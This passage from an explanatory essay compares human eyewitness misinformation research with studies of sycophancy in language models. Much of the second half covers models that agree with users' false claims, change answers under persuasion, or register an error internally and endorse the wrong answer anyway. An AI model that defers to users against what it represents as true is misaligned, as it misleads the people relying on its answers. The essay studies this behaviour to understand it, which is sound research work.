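d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ is sensitivity and c is the criterion. A higher c means more reluctance to say yes.

Tversky and Tuchin's controls had a hit rate of 65% and a false-alarm rate of 24%, so their d′ is 0.39 + 0.71, or about 1.1. Misled students had a hit rate of 43%. If the narrative had only made them more reluctant to say yes, their d′ would still have been 1.1, and they would have accepted only about 10% of new items. They accepted 24%, as controls did, so their d′ was about 0.5, and general caution can't account for that drop.

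These figures are group averages, and each student answered about only one misled item, so they don't show that half the memory was gone. More importantly, the calculation assumes that students applied the same criterion to Coke and to Sunkist. A student who remembers the Coke but has read about a 7-Up may want stronger evidence before saying yes to Coke, but would reject Sunkist just as before. The hit rate then falls while the false-alarm rate stays the same, so d′ drops even though the memory of the Coke is intact.

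Mike, who remembers a hammer but trusts Maria's account of a screwdriver, would produce this pattern. So neither Belli's comparison nor signal detection theory can distinguish people who have lost the memory from people who still have it but defer to someone else.

The theory is also limited because it treats evidence as a single quantity, regardless of its source. If we calculate how well misled students could tell the original item from the suggested one, d′ is about −0.5, as if their memories favored the wrong item. But 7-Up felt familiar because they had just read about it, and they needed to know where they had encountered it.

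### Making the narrative's answer wrong

In 1990, Stephen Lindsay removed subjects' reason to defer to the narrative by telling them, at the time of the test, that it contained no correct answers to any of the questions. Gamble (1999), in *Effects of Instructions and Delay of Recall on Memory*, describes the method, which Lindsay adapted from experiments by Larry Jacoby and colleagues.

In an ordinary misinformation experiment, remembering the narrative and trusting it both lead a subject to answer "7-Up". Psychologists call Lindsay's instruction an opposition instruction because it sets these against each other. A subject who remembers reading about the 7-Up knows that answer is wrong, and a subject who wants to please the experimenter will also avoid it. Subjects should report it only if they have forgotten where it came from or are guessing, and the control condition measures how often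 people guess it.

Lindsay also varied how hard it was to tell the two sources apart. In the low-discriminability condition, subjects received the narrative minutes after the slides, in similar circumstances, and took the test two days later. In the high-discriminability condition, they saw the slides, came back two days later for the narrative, and took the test right away.

Misled subjects still reported suggested details as things they had seen more often than controls did when the sources were hard to tell apart, but not when they were easy to tell apart. In both conditions, though, they recalled fewer original details on misled items than on control items. Even when subjects could identify the answers they had to avoid, they had trouble producing the right ones. Lucky guesses can't explain this, because a subject who knows the drink wasn't a 7-Up has fewer brands to guess from and should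 do better than a control.

However, under this instruction, a subject who remembers the Coke but wrongly believes it came from the narrative will leave it out, and the researcher will count it as forgotten. The next set of experiments showed that people occasionally make this mistake about the source.

### Asking for both answers

In *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments* (1994), Belli, Lindsay and colleagues warned subjects that the narrative was wrong about some details, then asked them to write down whatever they remembered about each object. A subject who remembered both a Coke and a 7-Up could report both instead of having to leave one out.

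In the first of four experiments by Belli and colleagues, 72 students took the test twelve minutes after the slides. They recalled 47.2% of the originals on control items and 36.8% on misled items. Some of the difference came from guessing. A control subject who remembers nothing may write down a popular brand and be right, whereas a misled subject already has an answer, 7-Up. When Belli and colleagues gave the test to 36 people who had never seen the critical details, guesses would have been right 7.8% of the time on control items and 2.8% on misled items. Correct guesses could explain about half of the ten-point gap.

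The third experiment measured guessing more carefully. Each of 288 students saw slides that showed only three of six critical details. Students guessed the missing details at similar rates in all conditions. Of the details they had seen, they recalled roughly 36% on control items and 26% on misled items. The narrative omitted some control items, and students recalled these about as well as the ones it mentioned neutrally. So the neutral wording had not inflated the control scores by reminding students of what they had seen. A fourth experiment produced a larger gap, 43% versus 27%, among the 40 students who saw the details.

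These losses occurred with the same slides and short delays that usually produce no effect on the modified test. Belli and colleagues suggest that the tests lead people to search their memories differently. When asked about the drink, a misled subject thinks of the 7-Up first, because that memory is more recent and prominent, and may stop there. On the modified test, 7-Up isn't among the choices, so the subject keeps searching and eventually remembers the Coke. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which subjects took longer to choose the original on the modified test when they had been misled about it. If they are right, the original memory survives, but the subject often fails to reach it unless the test rules out the first answer that comes to mind.

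A faint memory might still explain the result. A subject who vaguely remembers a hammer may report it when nothing else comes to mind, but not when they have a vivid memory of a screwdriver. Belli and colleagues encouraged guessing in three of the experiments to draw out such faint memories, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. They also point out that even this would be a change in how the subject experiences the memory, not only in what the subject chooses to say.

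### Do people believe they saw it?

A person can report the suggested item without claiming to remember it. Gamble cites a 1991 study by Ryan and Geiselman in which some participants noticed that the narrative contradicted their memories. They accepted its version anyway because they didn't think researchers would deliberately give them false information.

Maria Zaragoza suspected this was common. In 1989, Zaragoza and Koshmider let subjects distinguish what they remembered seeing from what they had read or merely believed. Misled subjects were then no more likely than controls to claim they remembered seeing the suggested items.

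The second experiment by Belli and colleagues had a different result. They clearly told 77 high-school students that the story contained misleading details, and gave them two blanks for each object, one for what they had seen in the slides and one for what they had read. On misled items, students wrote the suggested detail in at least one blank 103 times, and in 33 of those cases (32%) they said they had seen it in the slides. In 28 of the 33, they wrote it in both blanks, so they knew they had read it and thought they had seen it as well. Students claimed to have seen the detail on 21% of all misled items, compared with 6% of control items, where the story had not suggested it.

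Many of the students seem to have believed that the suggested object was in the slides. Compliance is a poor explanation, because they had been warned and could show that they remembered the story without pretending to have seen anything. In 1994, Zaragoza and Lane also found that people often claimed to remember seeing things that had only been suggested to them, especially when the suggestion came in a question.

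Students less often made the opposite mistake of saying they had read a detail they had only seen. In the third experiment, they said they had both seen and read 14% of the suggested details they reported, but only 5% of the original ones. Belli and colleagues think this is because people picture a scene as they read about it, and the picture later resembles a memory of seeing, whereas people who look at slides rarely imagine a page of text.

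Someone who misremembers the source in this way has changed their belief, even if the original memory is undamaged. The students who reported both cans on Tversky and Tuchin's test may be examples.

### Source monitoring in language models

Lindsay's instruction could easily be given to a language model by telling it that every answer in a document is wrong, but this wouldn't test whether the model remembers where it got an answer. The document is still in the context, so the model can look up which answer to avoid. If the model then returns to its original answer, it can evidently still use what it learned in training. We wouldn't know what it treated as true before the instruction, because the instruction is itself new evidence against the document.

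In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested more directly whether models can identify sources. They adapted a task in which people distinguish words they imagined from words they read. The model is given a pair of words and copies the second, or is given one word and makes up a second. It then has to label the second word as external or its own. They tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Meta's Llama models, all much less capable than current frontier models.

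When asked immediately, every model identified all of its own words correctly, but accuracy on supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 70B scored 94.4% in a single reply and 100% with the steps in separate turns, whereas Gemma 3 12B scored 47.9% with separate turns. Some of the errors began when a model miscopied the supplied word. Gemma 3 12B failed to reproduce it in 63.2% of single-reply trials, and a model that substitutes a different word isn't obviously wrong to call that word its own.

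In a second experiment, the models worked through ten or twenty pairs before being asked about sources. Without feedback, average accuracy was 76.3% for supplied words and 38.5% for the models' own. Sensitivity (d′) was close to zero for most of the models, so they could hardly tell the two apart. The higher accuracy on supplied words could come from a bias toward calling words external, since a model that always gave that answer would score 100% on supplied words and 0% on its own. In 376 of 400 runs without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 27B got all of its own words wrong.

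Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a d′ of 2.0 after ten pairs and 1.6 after twenty. Across all conditions, its odds of judging a source correctly were about 4.5 times those of Gemma 3 12B, while the other four models' odds were between 1.2 and 1.6 times Gemma's. Telling the models after each answer whether they had been right raised Llama's d′ to 2.3 at the shorter length. It lowered Gemma's to about −1, which means Gemma was systematically giving the reverse of the right answer.

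In this second experiment, models' confidence ratings did not predict their accuracy once the researchers accounted for differences between models and conditions. Such ratings would therefore be a poor substitute for checking the source.

The low scores may partly reflect the set-up. Ranjan and colleagues left each model's context length at the software's default. If the longer conversations exceeded it, the tested words would have dropped out of the context before the test, and the models could only have guessed. Llama's results make this less likely for the shorter conversations. The task also contained no false claims, so it shows whether a model can keep track of a source but not what happens when two sources conflict.

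### How a model reports its source

The relevant question for a misled model is whether its answer came from the document or from its parametric knowledge. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) investigated how four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters produce their replies to this question. A model might reread the document and check whether it supports the answer, or it might rely on information left over from when it first answered.

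The researchers could separate these possibilities because a model stores activations called keys and values for every word it processes, and uses them when it processes later words. A word's key determines how much the model attends to that word later, and its value determines what information the model takes from it. Researchers can swap these stored activations after the model has answered, without changing the words.

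In one test, a model read a document saying that the capital of France is Tokyo, and answered "Tokyo". Researchers then removed the model's stored activations for the document or replaced them with those for an unrelated fact. When asked for its source, the model still named the original document. None of the four models ever changed its report after such an edit, although each could quote the replacement document when asked.

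The researchers then took two runs in which a model had answered "Paris", one with a document that supported the answer and one with an irrelevant document. They copied the stored activations for the question and answer from one run into the other. The model's report of where its answer came from matched the copied activations in every case, even though the document hadn't changed. The models were therefore relying on a trace of how they had processed the question, which is closer to human source monitoring than to looking something up.

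That trace may not be accurate. Afendulev and colleagues used only runs in which the model's original report was the one they expected, and they could not tell whether the trace showed that the model had used the document or only that the document contained a relevant answer. A model that reads "The capital of France is Paris" and answers "Paris" will name the document as its source, but it could have answered from memory.

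Reading the answer won't settle the matter either, as Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. They tested whether they could tell if a passage had been in a model's training data by comparing the model's activations with and without the passage in the context. Across nine models, their classifier ranked a passage from the training data above one from outside it between 71% and 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text did so 55% to 60% of the time.

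This falls well short of identifying the source of an answer. The model could have recalled a passage that was in its training data, but Yu and colleagues say their method doesn't show whether it did. The two groups of passages also came from different years, so the classifier may partly have detected their age. The classifier also failed on another collection of Wikipedia text.

### Knowing the source and using the wrong one

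A model can also give the wrong answer while its activations contain the right source. Song, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Source Is Not Enough*, played two statements to models that understand speech. In one example, the first statement said that a woman's backpack was orange, and the second said that her suitcase was purple. MOSS-Audio chose orange when asked to pick the suitcase's colour from four options.

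Song and colleagues trained three probes on the models' activations. One identified which statement the question was about, and the other two identified which option matched each statement. When MOSS-Audio chose the answer from the irrelevant statement, all three probes were right in 488 of 617 cases (79%). For a second model, MiMo-Audio, all three were right in 206 of 218 (94.5%). The activations usually contained the information needed for the correct answer, but the models didn't use it.

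Neither belief change nor report bias describes this well, because nothing suggests that MOSS-Audio had come to represent the suitcase as orange or that it was going along with anyone. A relevant comparison is the misled subject who remembers both cans and reports the more prominent one.

The form of the question mattered, as it did with people. Song and colleagues blocked the models' access to the irrelevant statement partway through the computation and also stopped newly generated words from drawing on it. MOSS-Audio's errors from the statement then fell from 151 to 2 when it answered in its own words, but only from 175 to 131 when it chose from a list, because the statement had already affected how the model processed the listed options. Tests of a misled model should therefore also include the question without the false answer as a choice.

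## Withdrawing the false claim or changing who sees the answer

Lindsay told people that the narrative was wrong so that they would have no reason to repeat its answers. Other researchers had already used such warnings to test whether false information replaces the original memory. They misled people about an event, told them afterwards that the account contained mistakes, and asked about the event again. They took it as a sign that the original memory had survived if the misled group then did as well as controls, and as a sign that the false information had replaced it if the errors continued.

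McCloskey and Zaragoza rejected this reasoning because it assumes that the narrative impaired people's memory. People with intact memories will also improve after a warning, because they stop deferring to the narrative. And people who never noticed the hammer will keep making errors, because they have no memory of it.

The score after a warning also depends on how people treat a memory of the wrong answer. In the earlier example, 40% of a misled group remember the hammer, and half of the rest remember only the screwdriver. Suppose the warning persuades everyone who deferred to the narrative to go back to the hammer. Those who remember only the screwdriver may still think they saw it, may distrust the memory and guess, or may remember reading about it, rule it out, and pick the hammer as the only remaining option.

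| What people do if they remember only the screwdriver | Score if 40% remember the hammer | Score if the narrative cut this to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Still think they saw it | 55% | 47.5% |
| Distrust it and guess | 70% | 65% |
| Choose the hammer by elimination | 85% | 82.5% |

A group that lost a quarter of its memories could therefore score 82.5% after a warning, while a control group that lost none scores 70%. A recall test largely avoids this problem, because knowing that the tool wasn't a screwdriver does little to help someone recall that it was a hammer.

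Warnings work fairly well. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to Protect Eyewitness Memory Against the Misinformation Effect*, pooled 25 studies and found that a warning given after the false information reduced the misinformation effect to less than half its size on average. In *Undoing Suggestive Influence on Memory*, Oeberst and Blank (2012) explained the whole manipulation to people who had already given misled answers, and the effect disappeared when they tested them again.

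These results are hard to reconcile with overwriting as the main cause of the errors, because an explanation can't restore a memory that no longer exists. They are still compatible with a small loss, such as the roughly 8% implied by Payne and colleagues' pooled results, because a single experiment would easily miss an effect that small.

Correct answers after a warning don't show that people never believed the false information. Suppose the police tell Mike that Maria was in another part of the shop and couldn't have seen the robber's tool. Mike will probably go back to saying "hammer", but he was sincere when he said "screwdriver". A warning removes errors that depend on trusting the source as well as errors that come from politeness, so we can't tell from a recovery which kind of error it was. Errors that remain after the warning are more informative.

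### Wrong answers from fellow viewers

*Following the Crowd* (Edelson, Sharot and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment designed to separate lasting errors from temporary ones. Thirty people watched a documentary-style film in groups of five. Three days later, each person answered questions about it alone. Four days after that, they answered again in a brain scanner, where they could see answers attributed to the other four people in their group. For some questions that a participant had previously answered correctly and with some confidence, all four answers were false.

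Participants went along with the false answers about 68% of the time. When they saw no answers from other viewers, they got about 16% of comparable questions wrong. A week later, the researchers told them that the other viewers' answers had been random and tested them again. Participants went back to the correct answer in about 59% of the cases where they had conformed, and repeated the error in the other 41%.

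Psychologists distinguish two reasons for conforming. One is normative influence, where people say something they don't believe to fit in. The other is informational influence, where they take other people's answers as evidence, which is sensible when four people who saw the same film all agree. The retraction removes both reasons, so either could have caused the errors that vanished.

The lasting errors are harder to explain by deference, but not all of them are due to the false answers. They make up 41% of 68%, or about 28% of the questions on which participants saw false answers. People got 16% wrong without any such influence, and they had another week to forget before the final test. The false answers may therefore account for 12 percentage points or less. Some participants may also have repeated a wrong answer because they remembered giving it the week before.

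The brain scans help because they were taken during the second test, before anyone had heard of a retraction. Errors that later persisted came with more activity in the amygdala, which is involved in emotional and social processing, than errors that later disappeared. They also came with stronger connectivity between the amygdala and the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories. Edelson and colleagues concluded that social influence had changed the memory itself. The scans show that the two kinds of error already differed when people made them. But this correlation can't rule out that some original memories were weaker to begin with, and that this produced both the different activity and the lasting errors.

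The same design would work for a language model. Deleting a false claim from the context always restores the original answer, because the weights haven't changed. A retraction leaves the claim in the context and adds a statement that it is worthless. If the model still gave the false answer after the retraction, the reason would be something other than politeness or trust in the source.

### Answering where the user can't see

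Changing the audience removes the social reason to agree without making the claim less credible. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often agreed aloud with a group that misjudged the length of a line, but agreed much less often when they wrote their answers privately.

Shapira and colleagues tried this with two frontier models from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and two from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used questions that the model being tested normally answered correctly, taken from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The user endorsed the wrong option that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated most likely.

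In one condition, the instructions said that the user would see the answer and might respond. In the other, they said that only an independent grader would see it and that the user could never find it out. Both said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's claim shifted answers towards the wrong option by a similar amount in both conditions, although models that agree in order to please the user should agree less when the user will never know.

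This result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions, so Shapira and colleagues ran two checks. They asked the models who would receive the answer, whether the user could respond and what determined the score. They also added a small game to the factual question. In one version, RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4. A model that understood the instructions would choose RELAY when the user could see the response and SAFE when only the grader could. In other versions, SAFE was always the better choice, which would expose a model that picked RELAY whenever the user was present. They say they verified that the models understood the audience and used this information when it mattered, but they give no pass rates, so it is hard to judge how well each model did.

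If the models did understand, the result is good evidence against strategic approval-seeking, in which a model adjusts its answer to whoever will see it. It is weaker evidence against a habit of agreeing. During training, a chat model's replies nearly always go to the person who stated the opinion, so the model may learn to agree with opinions without learning to check who will read the answer. It would then agree even when only a private grader sees the answer. Some work on the attention heads involved in sycophancy suggests that the model might still register the error, in which case its agreement would be report bias even though the person who stated the opinion won't see it.

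The instructions may also have weakened approval-seeking in both conditions by saying that approval didn't count. Users don't normally say this in conversation.

A model that still treated its original answer as true, and was trying to score well, should have given that answer to the grader. The model didn't, which makes belief change more plausible but doesn't establish it. The researchers observed only the model's answers, and a habit can make a model give an answer it doesn't represent as true.

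### When changing the answer is reasonable

Shapira and colleagues explain sycophancy as in-context updating in which the model gives the user's statement too much weight as evidence. The greater influence of credible sources supports this explanation, as do two other results. Models followed a source more often when the prompt gave its accuracy as 90% rather than 50% or 20%. And when the user and a professor endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to choose the professor's.

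Similarly, people are more likely to adopt another witness's account if they think that witness had longer to look at the scene.

Models still followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than when it came from an unnamed friend. A wrong answer from a lookup tool they had called themselves also influenced them strongly. For most models, the effect was nearly as strong when the user merely reported that the tool had given this answer, so it mattered more that the answer seemed to come from a lookup than that the tool itself delivered it.

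Some of these wrong answers may be perfectly rational. Suppose a model thinks that option A has an 80% chance of being right and option B a 10% chance. A source that is right 90% of the time then endorses B. If there are ten options and the source's errors fall evenly on the nine wrong ones, the source would name B with probability 0.9 if B is right and about 0.011 if A is right. By Bayes' rule, the odds of B against A become

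(0.10 × 0.9) / (0.80 × 0.011) ≈ 10

and the model should switch to B. If the source is right only 20% of the time, the odds are about 0.28 and the model should stay with A. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging an update and don't claim that models follow it.

A model that reasoned this way would have changed what it treats as true, at least while the claim was in its context. But sensitivity to sources doesn't prove that this happens, because a model may have learned that people expect it to repeat what textbooks say. A more authoritative source would then also produce more report bias.

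On the evidence account, a model can look less sycophantic merely because it rarely changes its answers. To test for this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had initially got wrong, and had the user or a credible source endorse the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98%. These figures don't measure how often the models were misled, because half of the endorsed answers were correct.

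Instructions to resist the user had a similar side effect. They mentioned only the user's claims but also made models less likely to accept claims from credible sources. The drop in acceptance of user claims was closely correlated with the drop for credible sources (0.87 for the frontier models).

The account fits less well with some results from two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Shapira and colleagues tested remarks that offer no evidence, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong option. On one set of questions, these wishes changed 58% of Llama's answers and 74% of Qwen's, while ordinary expressions of belief or doubt changed 57% and 51%. The models may have been answering to please the user, or they may have interpreted the wish as an instruction.

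In Llama, a warning also reduced the effect of wishes much more than the effect of arguments. A system prompt asking the model to consider whether a claim was correct before agreeing cut the effect of wishes from 58% to 4%. When the user gave a reason for the wrong answer, the same prompt reduced the changes only from 90% to 79%. So Llama's deference seems to have more than one cause. Shapira and colleagues ran the audience test only on the frontier models, so it doesn't show whether approval matters more in small ones.

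### Removing a thousand weights

If sycophancy and useful updating are the same process, they should depend on the same parts of the model. Shapira and colleagues tested this by deleting weights from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

They began with 512 examples in which the model had given in to a user. For each weight w, they estimated how much harder it would be for the model to produce those answers without it:

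Δ = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

Here ℓ is the loss, which rises as the model assigns a lower probability to the answer. A large positive Δ means setting the weight to zero should make the sycophantic answer less likely. They kept the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the rest to zero. These were about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen.

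On new questions with the same kinds of remarks, the share of answers that changed under the user's influence fell from 57% to 38% in Llama and from 51% to 29% in Qwen. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size made almost no difference. Scores on general tests stayed close to their earlier levels, although Qwen's fell from 68% to 64% on one broad knowledge test.

Credible sources also lost influence, although the researchers had used no examples of them to choose the weights. The table shows, in log-odds, how far each kind of claim moved the models' answers in the direction it encouraged.

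| Claim | Llama, before and after | Qwen, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Credible source endorses a wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Credible source endorses the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| User doubts a right answer | 3.33 → 2.97 | 14.05 → 8.53 |

Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources. About 39% of the weights selected in Llama, and 30% in Qwen, were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with different examples of sycophancy gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, while a selection based on recalling facts gave about 1%. The two behaviours therefore rely on some of the same weights, but far from all.

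This is good evidence that sycophancy in these models isn't a separate mechanism specific to users. It doesn't show whether the shared mechanism changes what the model treats as true or only what it says, because the researchers chose the weights for their effect on the answer. A weight that helps copy a suggested option into the answer would score as highly as one that helps change what the model treats as true.

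A user who doubts the model's answer without proposing another gives the model no answer to copy. In Llama, the deletion reduced the effect of a user's wrong suggestion by 35% but the effect of doubt by only 11%, so many of the deleted weights may have contributed to copying the suggestion. In Qwen, both effects fell by about 40%, which copying alone can't explain.

### Asking again after the persuasion

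Another way to try to rule out politeness is to ask the question separately from the argument. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because…*, noticed that models often flattered a user who was trying to persuade them of something false, so they didn't judge a model's belief from those replies. After each of up to four rounds of persuasion, they asked the original multiple-choice question again, then left the question and its answer out of the chat history. By this measure, persuasion changed 20.7% of the answers that GPT-4 had initially got right. However, they define a model's belief as its answer to a question, so their check can't show whether the belief changed or only the answer.

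Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, rebuilt the procedure with yes/no questions and six non-frontier models. After each round of persuasion, they gave the model a separate prompt asking for only a yes or a no, and took the more probable answer as its belief. They say this captures "actual belief shifts rather than surface-level response patterns". Llama 3.2 3B changed more than 95% of its correct answers on each of the three question sets, while GPT-4o-mini changed 16% on general knowledge and 57% on medical research.

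These figures mean different things depending on whether the persuasive messages were still in the context when the model answered, and the descriptions of the check conflict on this point. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues say that they ask the question again "without persuasion context". Elsewhere, they say only that they kept the check itself out of the conversation history and that each experiment took place in one continuous session.

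The persuasive messages were almost certainly still in the context when the model was asked the final question. Without them, the model would have received the same question as at the start, with the same weights, and would nearly always have given its original answer. That would not explain why Llama abandoned 95% of its answers or why the results depended on the style of persuasion. Keeping the messages also matches the procedure of Xu and colleagues, who removed only the check. The phrase in the appendix probably means the final prompt contained no new argument.

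The check is run with the persuasion still in the context, and it shows that the change extends beyond the model's reply to the persuader. The check is useful because those replies can be hard to interpret. In one conversation, GPT-4o-mini had said that the film *The Terminal* was based on a true story. The user then said it was not, and asked for a yes or no followed by an explanation. The model answered "No" and described the real refugee who had inspired the film. Its "No" could have meant "No, it wasn't" or "No, you're wrong". In the separate check, the model kept its original answer until the fourth round.

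But the check doesn't show that the model believes its new answer. A model that is going along with the user can keep doing so when it answers a second question in the same conversation. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o-mini first judged the remark "those alt right guys sound like they are on to something" implicitly hateful. After four rounds, the check recorded the opposite belief. Yet in the same round, the model told the user that the remark could lend credibility to racist ideologies, which supports its original judgement. The check doesn't show whether the yes/no answer or the explanation better reflects what the model treated as true.

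Removing the persuasion before asking again wouldn't help, because the original answer would return in either case.

In an experiment closer to a warning, Huang and colleagues also told the models in advance to maintain correct answers even when someone presented persuasive arguments. On questions chosen because persuasion had worked before, GPT-4o-mini then kept 95% of its correct answers instead of 60%, and Mistral 7B kept 72% instead of 36%. Qwen2.5 7B hardly improved, from 39% to 42%. The instruction didn't say which answers were correct, so GPT-4o-mini and Mistral could evidently still produce many of the right ones with the false arguments in context.

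These models may have judged the arguments better, or they may have stuck to whatever they said first. Huang and colleagues tested only false arguments, and they would have needed to include some correct ones to tell which. The instruction was also there from the start, so it may have prevented a change of belief rather than reversed one.

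## Models that register an error and agree anyway

In 1985, Loftus and colleagues wrote that it was "currently impossible" to observe subjects' memories directly. Researchers still can't do this with a witness, but Autore, O'Leary and colleagues came close with mice in *Adaptive Expression of Engrams by Retroactive Interference* (2023).

The mice spent ten minutes with two identical objects in one enclosure. An hour later, some of them spent ten minutes with a different pair in a second enclosure. The next day, all the mice returned to the first enclosure, which now held one object from each pair. Mice tend to spend longer on an object that is out of place. Those that hadn't had the second session spent longer on the out-of-place object, but those that had explored both objects equally, as if they no longer remembered which one belonged there.

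Before the mice saw any objects, Autore and colleagues labelled the hippocampal cells that became active in the first enclosure so that light could switch them on. Five minutes of light shortly before the test, with the original objects present, restored the mice's preference, but the objects alone did not. Five minutes with the original objects in the original enclosure also restored it, although that was too short a visit to create the memory from scratch. The later experience had evidently blocked access to the memory without destroying it. Five minutes with a misleading reminder, a false pairing of objects and enclosure, instead reversed the preference, and the labelled cells were no more active than in mice that had simply forgotten.

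The memory may not always survive unchanged. An, Yang and Wang (2026) found in *Contamination of Engram Coactivity Networks During Forgetting* that when mice explored something new soon after learning, the network of cells behind the memory was different at recall. Exploring something new after the memory had time to stabilise affected only the edges of the network.

These experiments help distinguish overwriting from blocked access. They can't address report bias, because nobody told the mice anything false. With a language model, researchers can also test whether its activations still mark a false claim as wrong while the model endorses it.

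### Reading an answer from the middle layers

At its last layer, L, a model converts the activations at the final position of the prompt into a score for every possible next word:

scores = W · norm(h_L)

Here h_L stands for the activations, norm rescales them, and W is a fixed table of weights. The "logit lens", which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same conversion to the activations h_ℓ from an earlier layer ℓ. The result is roughly the answer the model would give if it skipped the remaining layers.

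Unlike a truth probe, the logit lens needs no training and reads the activations the same way the model's last step does, so whatever it finds is in a form the model can use. But it misses any information that the model hasn't yet converted into an answer.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used the method on models that copy false examples. They gave each model up to 40 short texts labelled, for example, "positive" or "negative", then a new text to classify. In one condition, all the labels were wrong in a consistent way. Averaged over 14 sets of texts, GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, classified 65.5% correctly after correct labels and 37.4% after wrong ones. Readings from its layers were about equally accurate in both conditions up to layer 13, then diverged. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised accuracy after wrong labels to 47.7%.

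They traced part of the damage to attention heads, the components in each layer that copy information from earlier words in the context to the current one. Five heads in GPT-J's later layers copied the labels of similar examples. Removing those five reduced the gap between the two conditions by 38.9% on average, while removing five random heads hardly reduced it.

Halawi and colleagues had conjectured that a model shown wrong labels represents the right answer internally but imitates the wrong one. Their results support this only in part. At 47.7%, accuracy recovered little more than a third of what it had lost to the wrong labels, and in two other models, GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX, switching off the late layers added less than three points. A long run of consistent examples is also a kind of instruction, so a model that follows it may be using the labels as the prompt uses them, without accepting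 anything false.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the examples with a user's opinion. They tested seven models, each with roughly seven billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions after the user had endorsed a random wrong option. On average, the models chose that option 63.7% of the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, the readings for the correct option and the user's option were similar in the first ten layers, with or without the opinion, and separated between layers 16 and 19.

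With the opinion in the prompt, Wang and colleagues write, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". So despite the paper's title, the readings don't show the model settling on the right answer and then abandoning it. This pattern looks more like blocked access than report bias. They also swapped activations between runs with and without the opinion, which moved the answers in both directions. But in Llama they did this at the last layer, where the model has all but produced its answer, so the swap does little more than exchange one answer for another.

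### The same heads for false statements and false opinions

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) makes the most direct case for report bias. A sycophantic model might agree without distinguishing true claims from false ones, or it might register the error and agree anyway. Pandey argues for the second account, using twelve open models from Google, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral AI and Microsoft that range from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

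The models received two kinds of prompt. In one, a user answered a trivia question and asked, "Am I correct?" In the other, the model had to label a statement as true or false, with no user opinion in the prompt. Each prompt had one version with a wrong answer and one with a right answer, and the two tasks used different questions.

Pandey then looked for the attention heads that respond most to the difference. For each head, he averaged its output at the end of the prompt over the wrong answers and over the right ones, and measured the distance between the two averages:

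w = ‖ō_wrong − ō_right‖

A head with a large w behaves differently when the answer is wrong. Pandey ranked each model's N heads separately for the two tasks and compared the top √N from each ranking. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so the top 15 were compared. Thirteen heads were in the top 15 for both tasks, and about one would be expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

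Some heads may be active in any task. When Pandey replaced the true/false task in Gemma-2-2B with one that didn't require judging correctness, the overlap fell from 13 heads to five, so most of the overlap depended on judging correctness. Pandey also broke down the activations in Llama 3.1 8B into thousands of features. Of the 100 features that responded most to wrong opinions, 41 were also among the top 100 for false statements, and 24 were among the top 100 for telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The shared components therefore seem to evaluate statements fairly generally, with some emphasis on truth.

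Pandey set the output of Gemma-2-2B's 13 shared heads to zero. The model then agreed with wrong opinions 81% of the time, up from 28%, while its accuracy on the true/false task went from 69% to 70%. Zeroing other heads with outputs of similar size had a much smaller effect. Pandey concludes that the shared heads control deference and not knowledge.

Gemma agrees far more often without the heads that respond to the error, so those heads work against agreement, and the model agrees when something else outweighs them. This conflicts with Pandey's claim that the heads that detect a false statement "drive agreement with it".

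### Training that changed the agreement and kept the signal

According to Pandey, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the later Llama 3.3 70B have the same base weights and differ only in the training that followed. Comparing them shows what happens to the heads when a model becomes less sycophantic.

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong opinions | 39% | 3.5% |
| Heads on both top-72 lists | 57 | 51 |
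| Change in agreement after replacing the shared heads' outputs with averages | +3.5 points | +3 points |
| Change in agreement after removing the direction for wrong opinions | +10.5 points | +27 points |

For the last row, Pandey intervened on the activations as a whole by removing the direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones. This raised Llama 3.3's agreement from 3.5% to about 30%, so this model relies on the direction more than Llama 3.1 does when it contradicts a user. A natural interpretation is that Llama 3.1 already registered many errors without acting on them, and that later training taught the model to act on them. In that case, much of Llama 3.1's agreement was report bias.

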